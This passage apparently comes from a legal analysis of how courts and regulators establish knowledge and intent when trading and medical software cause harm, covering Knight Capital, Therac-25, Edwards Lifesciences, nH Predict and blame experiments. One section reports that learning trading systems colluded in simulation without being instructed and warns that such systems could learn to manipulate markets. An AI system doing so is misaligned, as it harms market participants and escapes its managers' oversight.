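A trader who wants an order filled would be unlikely to keep sending it to the back of the queue, so the function is fairly good evidence of what Sarao intended. It is weaker evidence against Thakkar, the developer, because a developer can understand exactly what a feature does without knowing how the customer will use it, and customers don't have to explain why they want it. A developer who suspected the truth and deliberately avoided asking might be wilfully blind, but prosecutors would still have to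 prove the suspicion. The case suggests that prosecutors need more evidence than the code, but it does not establish that developers are safe, because a deadlocked jury sets no precedent.

### Staff messages at Athena

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, used emails as evidence against Athena Capital Research, a high-frequency trading firm in New York. The SEC (2014) found that Athena had used an algorithm its staff called Gravy to manipulate the closing prices of thousands of shares between June and December 2009. The SEC described this as its first manipulation case against a high-frequency trading firm.

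Nasdaq sets closing prices in an auction at the end of each trading day. Suppose a share trades at $20.00 and buyers in the auction want 10,000 more shares than sellers are offering. Athena agrees to sell 10,000 at the closing price, whatever it turns out to be, and has to buy them first. If it buys most of them in the last two seconds before the auction, it might push the price up to $20.05. It then sells all 10,000 at $20.05, having paid less than that for many of them.

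Using its Gravy algorithm, Athena accounted for more than 70% of Nasdaq's volume in the affected shares in the seconds before the close.

But any large purchase can move a price, and an investment fund that needed shares by the end of the day might place similar orders. Under the fraud rule that the SEC used, Rule 10b-5, the trader must have intended to deceive, manipulate or defraud. The SEC found evidence of this intent in emails in which staff wrote of "owning the game". The Fordham Journal of Corporate & Financial Law quotes a manager's instruction to "make sure we always do our Gravy with enough size". The next day, Gravy's share of the firm's trading before the auction rose from 25% to 60%.

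In another email, Athena's chief technology officer forwarded colleagues an automated Nasdaq alert about suspicious trading, with the comment "Let's make sure we don't kill the golden goose". He might have meant that they should carry on, or that they should be more careful not to get caught. Either way, he had read the warning, so the SEC did not have to argue that he should have known about it.

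Athena paid $1 million without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested how much the emails proved. "Owning the game" might have been just a boast about beating competitors.

### Knight Capital and the 97 emails

Knight Capital, a large US broker, received automated warnings, but nobody acted on them. On 1 August 2012, its software turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the error to code that the company had stopped using nine years earlier.

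Knight's order router, SMARS, split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. A function called Power Peg had once done part of this job. Its counter stopped the child orders once they had filled the parent order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

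In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the old on-switch for Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven servers and missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. When the market opened on 1 August, orders with that switch turned on reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg. Without its counter, it sent child orders indefinitely.

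Knight traded more than 397 million shares. It ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and short about $3.15 billion of shares in another 74. It lost more than $460 million.

The first sign of trouble had come before the market opened. Between 8:01 and 9:30 a.m., as SMARS processed a separate set of early orders, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 automated emails that identified an error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

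Knight did not necessarily know about the faulty installation just because the system had detected an effect of it. According to the SEC, no one at the company had realised that the eighth server was different. A claimant could argue that Knight had constructive knowledge, and 97 emails in employees' inboxes would support this better than an unopened log file. But an employee who read "Power Peg disabled" might not have guessed that Power Peg was about to start trading.

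The SEC did not need to decide what Knight knew, because the agency's market access rule requires brokers that trade directly on exchanges to have controls "reasonably designed" to limit the risks. Knight's controls were inadequate whether or not anyone had read the emails. The SEC called the emails a potential opportunity to fix the problem and said that a procedure for monitoring them could have prevented the losses. It also faulted Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it.

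The SEC's order also states that one part of Knight's system "recognized" that the parent orders were complete, but that this information never reached SMARS. If that part and SMARS had been two employees, a court would have had to decide whether to combine what they knew. The SEC did not have to, because the missing connection between them was itself a failure of control.

After the market opened, senior staff saw large holdings building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop new orders. Knight's monitoring screen did not display the limit or raise an alarm. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those too.

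Knight paid a $12 million penalty, according to the SEC, and like Athena it settled without admitting or denying the findings. The order states that Knight "willfully" broke the rules. A footnote explains that this means only that "the person charged with the duty knows what he is doing", whether or not they know that they are breaking a rule.

Knight's penalty was twelve times what Athena paid for alleged fraud, so breaking a rule that requires no proof of intent can still be expensive. The comparison is rough because Knight was a much bigger firm and caused far more disruption.

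### Whether anyone can deceive a machine

Fraud normally involves a victim who believes something false. In *Kennison v Daire*, the Australian cash machine case, the courts reasoned that a machine has no mind that can be deceived. That reasoning would be a serious obstacle to fraud cases in modern markets, where the first "victim" of a trick is often a program.

Coscia's decoy orders targeted algorithms rather than people, but this was not an obstacle in his case. Park, his programmer, understood that the orders were meant to "get a reaction from the other algorithms". The firms behind those algorithms lost money, including one that lost $480 in 400 milliseconds. Coscia argued that his orders could not be deceptive because anyone could trade against them while they were open. Judge Ripple replied that real orders can still create a false impression of the market. The fraud statute also did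 not require a false statement, so prosecutors did not have to identify a lie or a person who believed it.

In 2007 and 2008, two Norwegian day traders, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, traded on the Oslo exchange against an algorithm belonging to Timber Hill, part of the American group Interactive Brokers. They used no decoy orders, but had worked out that the algorithm adjusted its prices after each trade without taking proper account of the trade's size.

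In a simplified version, every purchase raises the algorithm's price by 0.05 kroner. A trader buys 10,000 shares at 10 kroner and then makes nine tiny purchases. The ten purchases raise the price to 10.50 kroner, and the trader sells the 10,000 shares back to the algorithm for a profit of nearly 5,000 kroner.

Prosecutors said the small trades gave false signals about supply, demand and price, and an Oslo court convicted both men of market manipulation in 2010. Veiby's lawyer argued that predicting the computer's response did not make his client responsible for it. Norway's Supreme Court acquitted both men in 2012.

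The Norwegians' acquittal is easier to accept than an acquittal of Coscia would have been. They completed their trades and took the risk that the algorithm would behave differently next time, while Coscia's large orders signalled a wish to trade that he did not have. But someone who buys 50 shares only to move a price also gives a misleading impression of demand. Timber Hill had chosen to trade without a human dealer, who would probably have noticed the pattern after a few rounds and stopped trading.

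American prosecutors raised the question again in their case against Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, brothers who had studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In April 2023 they took about $25 million from trading bots on Ethereum, a public network for recording cryptocurrency transactions. The bots made "sandwich" trades, in which a bot detects that someone is about to buy a token, buys it first, and sells after that person's purchase pushes up the price.

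*The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) explains how the brothers used this against the bots. They submitted eight transactions as bait, and the bots placed trades around them. These trades went into a block, a batch of transactions awaiting approval. A program called a relay was supposed to keep the block's contents secret until a validator, the computer approving the block, had signed a summary of it. The brothers' validator sent back a signed summary with two important fields set to zero. The relay did not check those fields, so it released the contents. The brothers could then replace some of the transactions with their own. In one example from the trial, a bot exchanged $2.3 million in a dollar-linked token for other tokens worth $8.25.

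Prosecutors charged the brothers with wire fraud and other crimes. After a three-week trial, the jury could not reach a verdict, and Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial in November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025). The brothers then asked her to acquit them. DL News' *Court dispatch* reports that their lawyer compared the case to that of Avraham Eisenberg, who had also made millions from a flaw in cryptocurrency software. Another federal judge in Manhattan had overturned Eisenberg's fraud conviction in 2025.

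Clarke acquitted the brothers of all charges on 16 November 2026. Wire fraud requires a material misrepresentation, roughly a falsehood that could influence the person or thing that receives it. She found that the false fields "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient". The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* reports that she also saw no misrepresentations in the brothers' transactions, and that she said they did not take place on a regulated market with rules against such conduct. She did not decide whether the conduct was moral or broke another law. There will be no retrial, and prosecutors almost certainly cannot appeal, because the US Supreme Court ruled in 1977 that they may not appeal an acquittal that a judge enters after a jury deadlocks.

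Under this reasoning, a machine can still be deceived. If the relay had checked the two fields and a false value had caused it to release the block, the falsehood would have affected its behaviour. Clarke's test depends on what the software did with the information, not on whether it believed anything. The test may even be easier to apply to software than to people. A person might be wrong about whether a lie influenced them, but anyone who can read the relay's code can establish that it never used those fields.

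The test has the awkward consequence, however, that the less a program checks, the harder fraud is to prove. An attacker who sends false data may be guilty of fraud if the program checks the data thoroughly, but may not be if it checks little.

### Trading systems that learn to manipulate

In all these cases, a person had written the rule that the software followed, even if, as at Knight, everyone had forgotten it. Regulators have begun to worry about systems that learn their own strategies. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the British financial system, warned in a report on AI that a trading system might learn that it profits from market stress and act to make stress more likely. It also warned that such systems might collude or manipulate markets without their human managers intending or knowing it.

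Some experimental evidence supports the concern about collusion. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji reported in 2025 that simulated traders came to earn collusive profits, although nobody had instructed them to collude and they could not communicate. The traders used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. A simulated market is much simpler than a real one, so the result shows only that such behaviour is possible.

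If a system taught itself to place large orders and cancel them, its cancellation figures might match Coscia's, but no programmer could testify to being asked for a decoy. American prosecutors would have trouble proving that anyone intended to cancel the orders, unless an employee had noticed the pattern, understood it and left the system running.

European and British market abuse rules are easier to apply here because they cover trading that gives false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and regulators can impose civil penalties without proving that anyone meant to mislead. The American rule that Knight broke could also help, because it requires brokers to have controls designed to catch mistakes and ensure compliance with all regulatory requirements. A broker that never checked whether its system was spoofing might break that rule even if nobody at the firm knew about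 it.

Collusion is harder to detect with such controls. A broker can search its own orders for signs of spoofing, but if two firms' systems have learned not to compete, each may send orders that look ordinary. Detecting the collusion would require comparing both firms' trading records, which competitors do not normally share.

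## Regulatory and court records on medical software

When medical software harms a patient, it often does so through a person who trusted it. An operator starts a treatment because the screen shows the machine is ready, or a surgeon cuts where a display shows the tip of the instrument. Investigators then have to work out what both that person and the software's makers knew.

### The race condition in the Therac-25

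Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, built the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with radiation. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave massive overdoses to six patients. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from lawsuits and regulators' files.

The machine treated shallow tumours with an electron beam and deeper ones with X-rays, which it made by firing a much stronger electron beam at a metal target. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. If the software set the beam for X-rays and the turntable for electrons, the strong beam could reach the patient directly.

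This happened at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, on 21 March 1986. The operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, a common slip because most treatments used X-rays. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and returned to the bottom of the form within eight seconds. By then the software had already read "X-ray" and begun setting the magnets that steer the beam, which took about eight seconds. It should have checked for changes throughout that time. Because of a coding error, it checked only during the first of several short delays, and she made her correction after that. A separate part of the program did read the correction and moved the turntable:

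| Part of the system | Mode after the correction |
|---|---|
| Operator's screen | Electron |
| Turntable | Electron |
| Beam settings | X-ray |

Programmers call this a race condition, a fault that depends on the timing of operations. Fast typing triggered it, so an experienced operator was more likely to cause an overdose than a beginner. As Leveson and Turner explain, AECL later fixed part of the problem by making the software check for changes until it had set all the magnets. The program also treated the form as finished once the cursor reached the bottom line, even if the operator then moved it back up. AECL had to correct that separately.

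### What "Malfunction 54" told the operator

The screen displayed "beam ready", and the operator started the treatment. The machine stopped almost at once and displayed "Malfunction 54". A sheet on the side of the machine listed this as a "dose input 2" error, and no document at the hospital explained the phrase. According to Leveson and Turner, an AECL technician later testified that the error meant the dose had been either too high or too low.

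The display showed 6 units delivered out of the 202 the operator had requested, which suggested that the dose was too low. The machine also treated the fault as a low-priority pause, which she could clear with one key. It paused often, and in her experience the pauses had only been a nuisance, so she pressed the key.

The patient felt something like hot coffee on his back and was getting up to find help when the beam hit him again. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. He died five months after the overdose. Simulations estimated his dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, when his doctors had prescribed 180.

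In the strict sense, the machine had detected that something was wrong with the dose, but neither the code nor the display showed that it was an overdose. Unlike the staff at Knight Capital, who had not read their warnings, this operator read hers, and pressing the key was a reasonable response to what the screen showed. It is hard to say that she knew, or should have known, that she was giving a second overdose.

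### AECL's belief that an overdose was impossible

AECL's engineers spent a day testing the Tyler machine and could not reproduce the fault. One of them reportedly said that the Therac-25 could not overdose a patient, and they suggested that the man had received an electric shock. An independent engineering firm found no electrical problem, and the hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later, "Malfunction 54" appeared again after the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died within three weeks.

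The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then investigated. The operator remembered exactly what she had typed, and they practised until they could produce the error message at will. When an AECL engineer called the next day to say he could not reproduce it, Hager told him to type faster. AECL soon measured a dose of 25,000 rads on its own machine.

AECL had little basis for its confidence. Its 1983 safety analysis assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and it left out any that remained. It put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion without justifying the figure. The earlier Therac-20 contained the same coding error, but separate circuits kept the beam off, so the error only blew fuses. The Therac-20's clean record was therefore partly evidence that those circuits worked. When AECL designed the Therac-25, it left out some of these protections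 and relied on software instead.

Hospitals believed AECL's assurances about the Therac-25. After a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn in December 1985, AECL wrote that no malfunction or operator error could have caused it. The company had already told the hospital that recent changes had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. Staff looked for other causes and even X-rayed the woman's heating pad, but its wires did not match the stripes.

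Hager recalled AECL staff telling him after the first Tyler accident that they knew of no overdoses. Leveson and Turner find this odd, because AECL already knew of an accident in Hamilton, Ontario, and a complaint from Yakima, and was learning of a lawsuit in Georgia around that time. On these facts, a claimant would have a good argument for constructive knowledge, since a reasonable manufacturer would have connected the reports.

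Actual knowledge and wilful blindness would both be harder to prove if the engineers sincerely believed that an overdose was impossible, because they would not have suspected the truth. Under these standards, an overconfident engineer is treated more leniently than one who suspects a problem and avoids confirming it, even though the overconfident engineer may do more damage.

A court applying the programmer test from *Quoine* to the Therac-25 would have struggled to find a witness. One person wrote the machine's software over several years and left AECL in 1986. In one lawsuit, the AECL employees whom lawyers questioned could not describe his training or experience, and the parties settled before he testified.

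### What Edwards Lifesciences knew

Edwards Lifesciences, a Californian maker of heart devices, had much better information about a fault in its monitor. In October 2004, Paramjit Singh had a bypass operation in Everett, Washington, with an Edwards catheter in his heart. The monitor controlling the catheter malfunctioned and turned off its own safeguards. The catheter then heated up and destroyed his heart. A mechanical device kept him alive for 11 weeks until he received a transplant. The anti-rejection drugs then gave him blood cancer.

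*Singh v. Edwards Lifesciences Corp* (Grosse, 2009), the Washington appeals court's opinion, traces the fault to "Layout 6", code from an earlier model that Edwards had abandoned but never removed, much as Knight had left Power Peg on its servers. The company's main software designer described the bug in a memo in July 1998. Edwards released more monitors with the code in 2000. In October 2002, a catheter caught fire during an operation in Japan, moments after staff had taken it out of the patient. Edwards linked the fire to Layout 6 but decided not to recall the monitors or warn hospitals. Instead, it planned to remove the code from any monitor that came in for repair.

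The 1998 memo is limited evidence because it concerned monitors that crashed when someone attached a faulty cable. By itself it resembles the list of potential steering faults in *Molander*. After the fire, though, Edwards knew that the code could overheat a catheter during surgery. The decision to remove the code during repairs is probably the most damaging evidence, since it shows that the company could fix the fault and thought the fix worth making. Singh's lawyers went further, alleging in court papers that Edwards had developed a fix in 1999 and knew by March 2003 that the code had no use and could only do harm, according to The Daily Herald's *Man sues after medical device destroys his heart*.

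The hospital had 11 of the monitors, and Edwards had already removed the code from three of them. A warning would have allowed the surgeons to choose one of those three.

Edwards admitted that it owed Singh compensation but argued that the hospital should share the blame for using a defective cable. One of the cable's prongs was less than a millimetre too short. The jury assigned the hospital 0.1% of the fault. It awarded the Singh family $31.75 million in compensation and Singh another $8.35 million in punitive damages, about 1% of Edwards's net worth.

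The punitive award required a finding of malice. In California, malice includes despicable conduct in wilful and conscious disregard of other people's safety, so the jury did not have to find that anyone wanted to hurt a patient. The trial judge, Linda Krese, refused to reduce the award. She said Edwards had shown "reckless disregard for the safety of others", according to The Daily Herald's *Jury's $40 million award stands in cooked-heart case*. Edwards called the punitive award "contrary to the facts and the law" in a statement that Medical Device Daily carried.

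On appeal, Edwards argued that Washington's law should apply, because Washington allows punitive damages only when a statute provides for them. The appeals court applied California's law and upheld the award, because people at Edwards had discovered the defect in California and decided there not to warn anyone, and this counted for more than where the injury happened.

Tesla could argue in *Banner* that its driver assistance was state of the art, but Edwards could not make that argument for code that did nothing useful.

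### The opioid alert

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company that sold software for patients' health records, intended what its software did, unlike AECL and Edwards. Practice Fusion's software could display an alert while a doctor had a patient's record open, a feature called clinical decision support. According to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* (2020), the company asked an opioid maker for nearly $1 million to create an alert that would cause doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids.

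Prosecutors found the corrupt intent in how the alert came about. The alert alone would have revealed little about that intent, because a medical society might also want doctors to see a reminder about treating pain, and the code could be almost the same. Practice Fusion had asked for money in return for a rise in prescriptions. Muoio reports in *Allscripts' Practice Fusion admits to illegal kickbacks from opioid maker* that the payments let drug makers' marketing staff influence the design. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Practice Fusion to pay $145M settlement, resolves kickback allegations*, drug companies also helped set the criteria for when an alert appeared, and the alerts did not always reflect accepted medical standards.

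The departures from medical standards undermine the innocent explanation. If an alert appears for patients the guidelines do not cover, its designers need a reason for including them, and higher sales would be one. These departures are the same kind of evidence as Coscia's request for a "decoy".

US law makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully take payment for recommending products that federal health programmes cover. The relevant intent therefore concerned the payment. Prosecutors did not need to show that Practice Fusion wanted patients to become addicted, or that the alert had changed a particular doctor's prescription. The alert's effect on a prescription would have been difficult to prove because each doctor still made the final decision.

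Practice Fusion agreed in January 2020 to pay $145 million, about $26 million of it in criminal fines and forfeiture and $118.6 million in civil settlements. The civil settlements also covered other allegations, including that the company had misrepresented what its software could do. Prosecutors deferred the criminal case and would drop the charges if the company complied with the agreement. Covington's *Electronic Health Record Company Settles Department of Justice Kickback Probe* (2020) describes the case as the Justice Department's first criminal action against a health-records company.

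Practice Fusion admitted taking the kickbacks, so its intent is better established than Athena's. Allscripts, which bought Practice Fusion in 2018, replied that the conduct came before the purchase, according to KFF Health News' *Health Tech Company Resolves Allegations It Helped Set Up System*.

### Intended use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers a seller's intent even when nobody suspects wrongdoing. A product is generally a medical device if its seller intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, and the intended use affects how much evidence the FDA requires before the product goes on sale. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Meaning of intended uses* defines intended use as the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for the label. "Objective" means the FDA judges intent from outward evidence and does not have to establish what anyone privately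 thought.

Suppose a company sells an app that photographs moles. The app is probably not a medical device if the company offers it as a diary for keeping dated pictures, but the same code becomes one if the company advertises that it can tell users whether a mole is cancerous. The company cannot avoid this just by calling the app a diary, because a hidden feature that scores each mole for cancer risk would be evidence of a medical purpose.

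In 2021, the FDA added "design or composition" to the list of evidence in its rule on intended use. Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use* (2021) also lists internal company documents, the circumstances of the sale and claims the company never made in public. An engineer's email about what the mole app is really for could therefore affect how the FDA regulates it.

The 2021 rule also removed a sentence that could require new labelling once a manufacturer knew that people were using its device for another purpose. The FDA had proposed deleting the sentence in 2015 but kept it in 2017, drawing what FDA Law Blog's *The 6-Year Saga Finally Ends* (2021) calls a "firestorm". According to LexBlog, mere knowledge of such a use now creates no new labelling duty.

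The *Model Penal Code* draws the same distinction between purpose and knowledge. It seems sensible here, because American doctors may lawfully use a device in ways the FDA has not approved, and its maker will often hear about it. But if the maker then redesigns the device to suit the unapproved use, that is evidence that the maker intends it.

### Computer-assisted detection and diagnosis

Intended use also separates software that detects from software that diagnoses. Under the FDA's rules for medical images, computer-assisted detection software marks parts of an image that might be abnormal so that the clinician looks at them. Computer-assisted diagnosis software also assesses what is there, for example by estimating the probability that a lump is malignant. In an automated car, the rough equivalents would be detecting an object and classifying it.

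In both cases, a clinician makes the final diagnosis. The FDA has also authorised a few systems that work without a clinician. In 2018, it allowed the first system that screens for diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the image.

The software's regulatory class affects what a lawyer can fairly claim after a mistake. Detection software might mark a spot on a breast scan that the radiologist judges harmless but that turns out to be cancer. The software only marked a place to look, so the patient's lawyer would be overstating the case by saying that the computer detected the cancer and the doctor ignored it. Few people who go for screening have cancer, so most marks point to harmless tissue, and a radiologist who treated every mark as cancer would order many needless biopsies. The lawyer's claim would be much stronger if diagnostic software had given the spot a 90% chance of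 being malignant.

If the software had marked nothing, its maker would argue that the radiologist was supposed to read the whole image anyway. Carmakers make a similar argument about driver assistance. The argument is fair if radiologists do read the whole image, but less fair if the maker knows that busy radiologists have come to rely on the marks.

### Who decided in the nH Predict case

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth Group centres on the insurer's promise about who would make decisions. Patients and their families, including the estate of Gene Lokken, sued in Minnesota in November 2023. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the federal health programme mainly for people over 65. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses a program called nH Predict to estimate, among other things, how long a patient will stay in a nursing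 facility after leaving hospital. The *Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth used the program to end or refuse cover without regard to patients' medical needs.

Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the patients' claims against UnitedHealth in February 2025 because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the contract claims proceed because UnitedHealth had stated in its documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The patients can therefore win those claims by proving that the software made the decisions, without having to prove that any refusal was medically wrong.

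In its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group denies using nH Predict to refuse care. According to the company, about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, can approve care, but only its medical directors, about 122 licensed physicians, can refuse it. The company says these physicians review each case individually without relying on nH Predict, and that the program helps staff plan for a patient's discharge, such as by arranging care at home.

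According to the same document, coordinators also use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs to be in the facility. Suppose the program predicts a stay of 14 days for a woman who will need 20. The coordinator schedules a review for day 13 and refers the case to a physician, who ends her coverage. UnitedHealth could truthfully say that a physician made the decision, even though the patient would have faced no review that day without the prediction. How far the decision can be attributed to the program would then depend largely on how freely the physician could disagree with the prediction.

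If managers judged employees by how closely patients' stays matched nH Predict's predictions, a physician's signature would be weak evidence of who made the decision. In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over evaluation, pay and disciplinary records for the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about this care (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). UnitedHealth must also produce documents on how nH Predict works, its development goals, and whether its designers meant it to "supplant physician decision-making".

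The court refused to order disclosure of nH Predict's source code, data and underlying medical guidelines because it was not persuaded that they were relevant to the contract claims. This probably hurts the patients less than it may seem, since the code could show how the program calculates 14 days but not what a physician did with that figure.

The court also cited a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's refusal rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing suggests that the program contributed, but UnitedHealth hired naviHealth at the same time as it started using the program, so the increase could have come from new managers or stricter policies.

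The patients also claim they overpaid for their insurance. According to *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), they would not have paid the same premiums had they known that nH Predict would replace the review they were promised. On this theory, even a member who was never wrongly refused coverage could have lost money. In August 2026, UnitedHealth asked to add the defence that courts should not second-guess prices filed with a regulator, and the patients objected that the request came far too late. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to certify a class action, and expects the case to be ready for trial in about December 2027.

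### Counting injuries from surgical navigation

The TruDi Navigation System shows sinus surgeons where the tip of an instrument is inside a patient's head. In 2021, when TruDi had been on sale for about three years, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the system. The FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before the change, and received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events afterwards, according to Aaj News' *AI-enhanced medical device faces scrutiny after injury reports* (2026), which relays a Reuters investigation. At least ten people were reportedly injured between late 2021 and November 2025.

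That is roughly nine times as many reports per year, but the system did not necessarily become nine times as dangerous. The figures do not show how many operations used TruDi in each period, and if surgeons used it nine times as often, the rate per operation would be unchanged. In *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, Reuters also cautions that FDA reports may be incomplete and are not meant to determine causes. Nobody has published a second-by-second timeline of these operations like the NTSB's for the Tempe crash.

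In one reported case, a surgeon punctured the base of a patient's skull. In two others, patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both have sued in Texas. One suit claims that TruDi was "arguably safer" before Acclarent added AI. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, replied that the reports show only that surgeons were using a TruDi system when something went wrong.

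AI errors are also hard to separate from other software errors. According to an FDA recall notice, a version of TruDi's software displayed the tip of certain curettes (scraping instruments) in the wrong place, which could lead to leaks of spinal fluid, impaired vision or damage to the skull base. A patient injured this way might blame the AI, but a wrong measurement for one model of instrument could cause the same error in ordinary software.

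Broader counts have similar problems. Tom's Hardware's *Adding AI to sinus surgery system saw malfunctions rocket* reports Reuters' finding that medical AI devices have been recalled at twice the usual rate. This is a reason for concern, but a company may recall a device before it hurts anyone, and a careful company may recall more often than a careless one.

Fernihough, one of the Texas plaintiffs, alleges that Acclarent knew the AI could give inconsistent and inaccurate results, according to MedBound Times. Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed TruDi and did not design or make it. If that is right, her lawyers may need to look for evidence of that knowledge at another company, although the recall notice names Acclarent as the recalling firm.

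Her allegation would also have to be more specific to support a finding like the one against Edwards. Almost anyone who sells a machine-learning system knows that it is sometimes wrong. Much stronger evidence would show that someone at the company knew TruDi was misplacing instruments by a dangerous distance and let surgeons keep using it without a warning.

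## Experiments on how people blame machines

Psychologists study how people assign blame by giving them short written accounts of an incident, changing some words or facts between groups, and asking who was at fault. They often report the result as an effect size called d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

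### Changing the subject of a sentence

The best-known experiment on wording was about blaming a person, not a machine. In *How much for a transitive?*, Fausey and Boroditsky (2010) asked 236 Stanford students to read about a Mrs Smith, whose napkin touched a candle and started a fire in a restaurant. In one version she "toppled the candle" and ignited the tablecloth, and in the other the candle toppled and the tablecloth ignited. Students who read the first version rated her blame at 4.8 out of 7, compared with 4.0 for the second (d = 0.53), and wanted her to pay $935 of the $1,500 damage, compared with $689.

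In a second experiment, 179 students learned that an independent panel had already rated Mrs Smith's blame as low, medium or high. The panel's rating had the larger effect on how much the students said she should pay, but the first version still added 26%. The third experiment used a real event, the 2004 Super Bowl show at which Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast. Among 589 people online, those who read that he "tore part of the bodice" fined him 53% more on average than those who read that part of the bodice tore. The wording made a difference even among people who watched the video.

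The effect of wording on how much people blame Mrs Smith seems to be real, at least in English. In *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame*, Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić (2022) repeated the first two experiments with a large American sample and got the same results. Among Croatian students, the wording had a smaller effect on blame and no clear effect on financial liability.

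Court records show a similar pattern but are harder to interpret. Fausey and Boroditsky found that, in trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913, 76% of cases whose records contained "broke it" ended in guilty verdicts, compared with 70% of those with "it broke". They accept that witnesses may have used "broke it" more often about guilty people. *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?* supports that explanation with an experiment in which people who watched an event and thought it intentional were more likely to describe it with phrases like "broke it".

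In 2008, opponents of the ballot title "Eliminates right of same-sex couples to marry" asked a California court to change it. The judge refused, finding "nothing inherently argumentative or prejudicial about transitive verbs". The experiments with Mrs Smith suggest that the judge was too confident.

### Describing an AI as a tool or an artist

In 2018, Christie's sold a portrait generated by an algorithm for $432,500. All the money went to the art collective that had selected and printed it, and none to the people who had written the code. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) used a similar story to test how descriptions of an AI affect the credit and blame given to the people around it. Some participants read that the AI was a tool used by a human artist, and others that it was an artist with human-like qualities. In some versions the picture sold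 at a prestigious auction, and in others it broke copyright law and led to a fine.

Participants who read about an AI artist gave more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm, and less to the human who had used the AI, than participants who read about an AI tool. About 320 people took part, and the published test statistics imply effects of roughly 0.3 to 0.4. In this story, human-like language moved responsibility from the AI's user to its developer. However, the AI artist also acted more independently than the tool did, so Epstein and colleagues could not tell how much of the effect came from the words.

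Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, used a story about the kind of harm that could lead to a lawsuit. A chatbot called Dr. A.I. recommended a dangerous cure for a cold. Several people went to hospital and one died. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error" after using what it "knew" about users' symptoms. In the other, the advice drew on the company's data, and the recommendation "was generated by" the system. The participants were 122 students, most of whom had little experience with AI.

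Petersen and Almor concluded that the human-like wording made the company seem less responsible, and made the AI seem more responsible to people with little experience of AI. The evidence for this is weak. On a scale from 1 to 100, the company's average responsibility was 72 with the human-like wording and 69 without it, the opposite of the reported effect. The AI's averages were 50 and 49. The reported effects appear only in a statistical model that accounts for each student's experience with AI.

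The conclusion about the company also conflicts with the art experiment, in which similar language led participants to hold the developer more responsible. This may be because the art story included a separate user who could be held less responsible, while the medical story did not. It is too early to claim that AI companies can escape blame by describing their products as if they were people.

### Whether people think a robot "knows"

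Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, asked 513 Americans about a story in which a potato grower's fertiliser polluted the local groundwater. Jarvis, who managed the fields, was an employee, a company or "a robot equipped with artificial intelligence", depending on the version. The versions also differed in whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, and in whether heavy rain diluted it or a dry season left many people ill.

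Participants attributed knowledge to Jarvis about as strongly when Jarvis was a robot as when Jarvis was a human or a company. With other factors set aside, what Jarvis knew accounted for about 22% of the variation in blame, and the type of agent for only about 4%. In all three cases, participants were more reluctant to agree that Jarvis had wanted to pollute the water than that Jarvis knew.

The experiment is also relevant to recklessness. Jarvis could know about the pollution, but whether anyone became ill depended on the rain. Under the *Model Penal Code*, Jarvis was therefore closer to taking a risk with people's health than to knowing they would fall ill. Participants were willing to blame a robot for this, though in the dry-season versions they blamed it less than the human or the company.

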